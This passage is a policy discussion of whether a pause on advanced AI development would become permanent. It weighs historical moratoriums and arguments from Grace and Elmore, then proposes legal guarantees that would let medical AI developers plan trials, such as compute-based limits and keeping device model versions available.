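In 2023 a critic of long pauses estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions on advanced AI that had no fixed end date and delayed its spread by more than ten years. The critic divides past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The first group includes the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the FDA's 2013 action against genetic tests sold directly to consumers, which the agency began to relax in 2015. The critic puts bans on human cloning and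 on editing embryos' genes in the second group. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor.

The critic also gives reasons to expect that an AI pause would be extended. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, so a pause that required proof might never end. Chips and methods would improve during the pause, so restarting would look more dangerous each year. People who supported the ban for other reasons, such as protecting jobs, might defend it after safety advocates were satisfied. Bostrom adds that leaders could keep deciding "not today". He thinks competition would usually prevent endless delay, unless one dominant power or an international body controlled the timing.

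The critic's historical examples are weaker than the critic's reasons. The critic counts a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that became permanent, because a treaty banned most such tests in 1963. But the moratorium had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. A few selected cases also cannot show how often temporary bans become permanent. There is little demand for cloning people or editing embryos, whereas many companies would want to sell better AI.

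Grace (2026) makes a similar point about demand in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Elmore, who supports a pause, also thinks it very unlikely that humanity would never build human-level AI (*Holly Elmore's Shortform*).

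Grace and Elmore have a good answer to the fear of a permanent ban, but a much shorter extension could hurt a medical company, whose investors may need their money back within ten years. Some supporters of a pause say it should have no fixed length and should end only when there is a consensus on safety. Suppose a legislature renews a pause every year, and each renewal has a one-in-ten chance of widening it to cover a company's product. The chance that the product remains uncovered after five renewals is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Few investors would fund a long trial on those terms if they could wait.

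### What a medical developer would need

A medical developer could accept an open-ended pause if the law guaranteed that an extension would not apply to its product. This arrangement would also suit safety advocates who do not want to promise an end date. Legislators could give a lasting guarantee to products that medical regulators have authorised, and to updates those regulators have approved. They could not safely promise the same for all training of specialised models, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. A guarantee for a fixed period, such as ten years, would still cover most trials.

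The limit should be one a company can check before it spends money, such as the computing power used in a training run. A limit based on a project's purpose would leave the company dependent on an official's judgement. The law should also state that companies may run existing models and correct faults in them. It should require a single office to answer questions about borderline cases within a set time. Companies that supply models for authorised devices should have to keep the versions those devices use available, unchanged except for agreed repairs, and give perhaps a year's notice before withdrawing them.

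These provisions would mostly stop a pause from making matters worse. To reduce the existing uncertainty, the FDA would also have to finish its guidance on generative devices, and EU legislators would have to decide how their two laws fit together. Both tasks would need deadlines and staff, and could start without a pause.

A cap on the computing power used to train models could meet most of these conditions if legislators wrote the guarantees into it. Amodei's short waiting period would create less new uncertainty, but it would do little to give medical researchers a stable model to test because it would not delay the release of new models.
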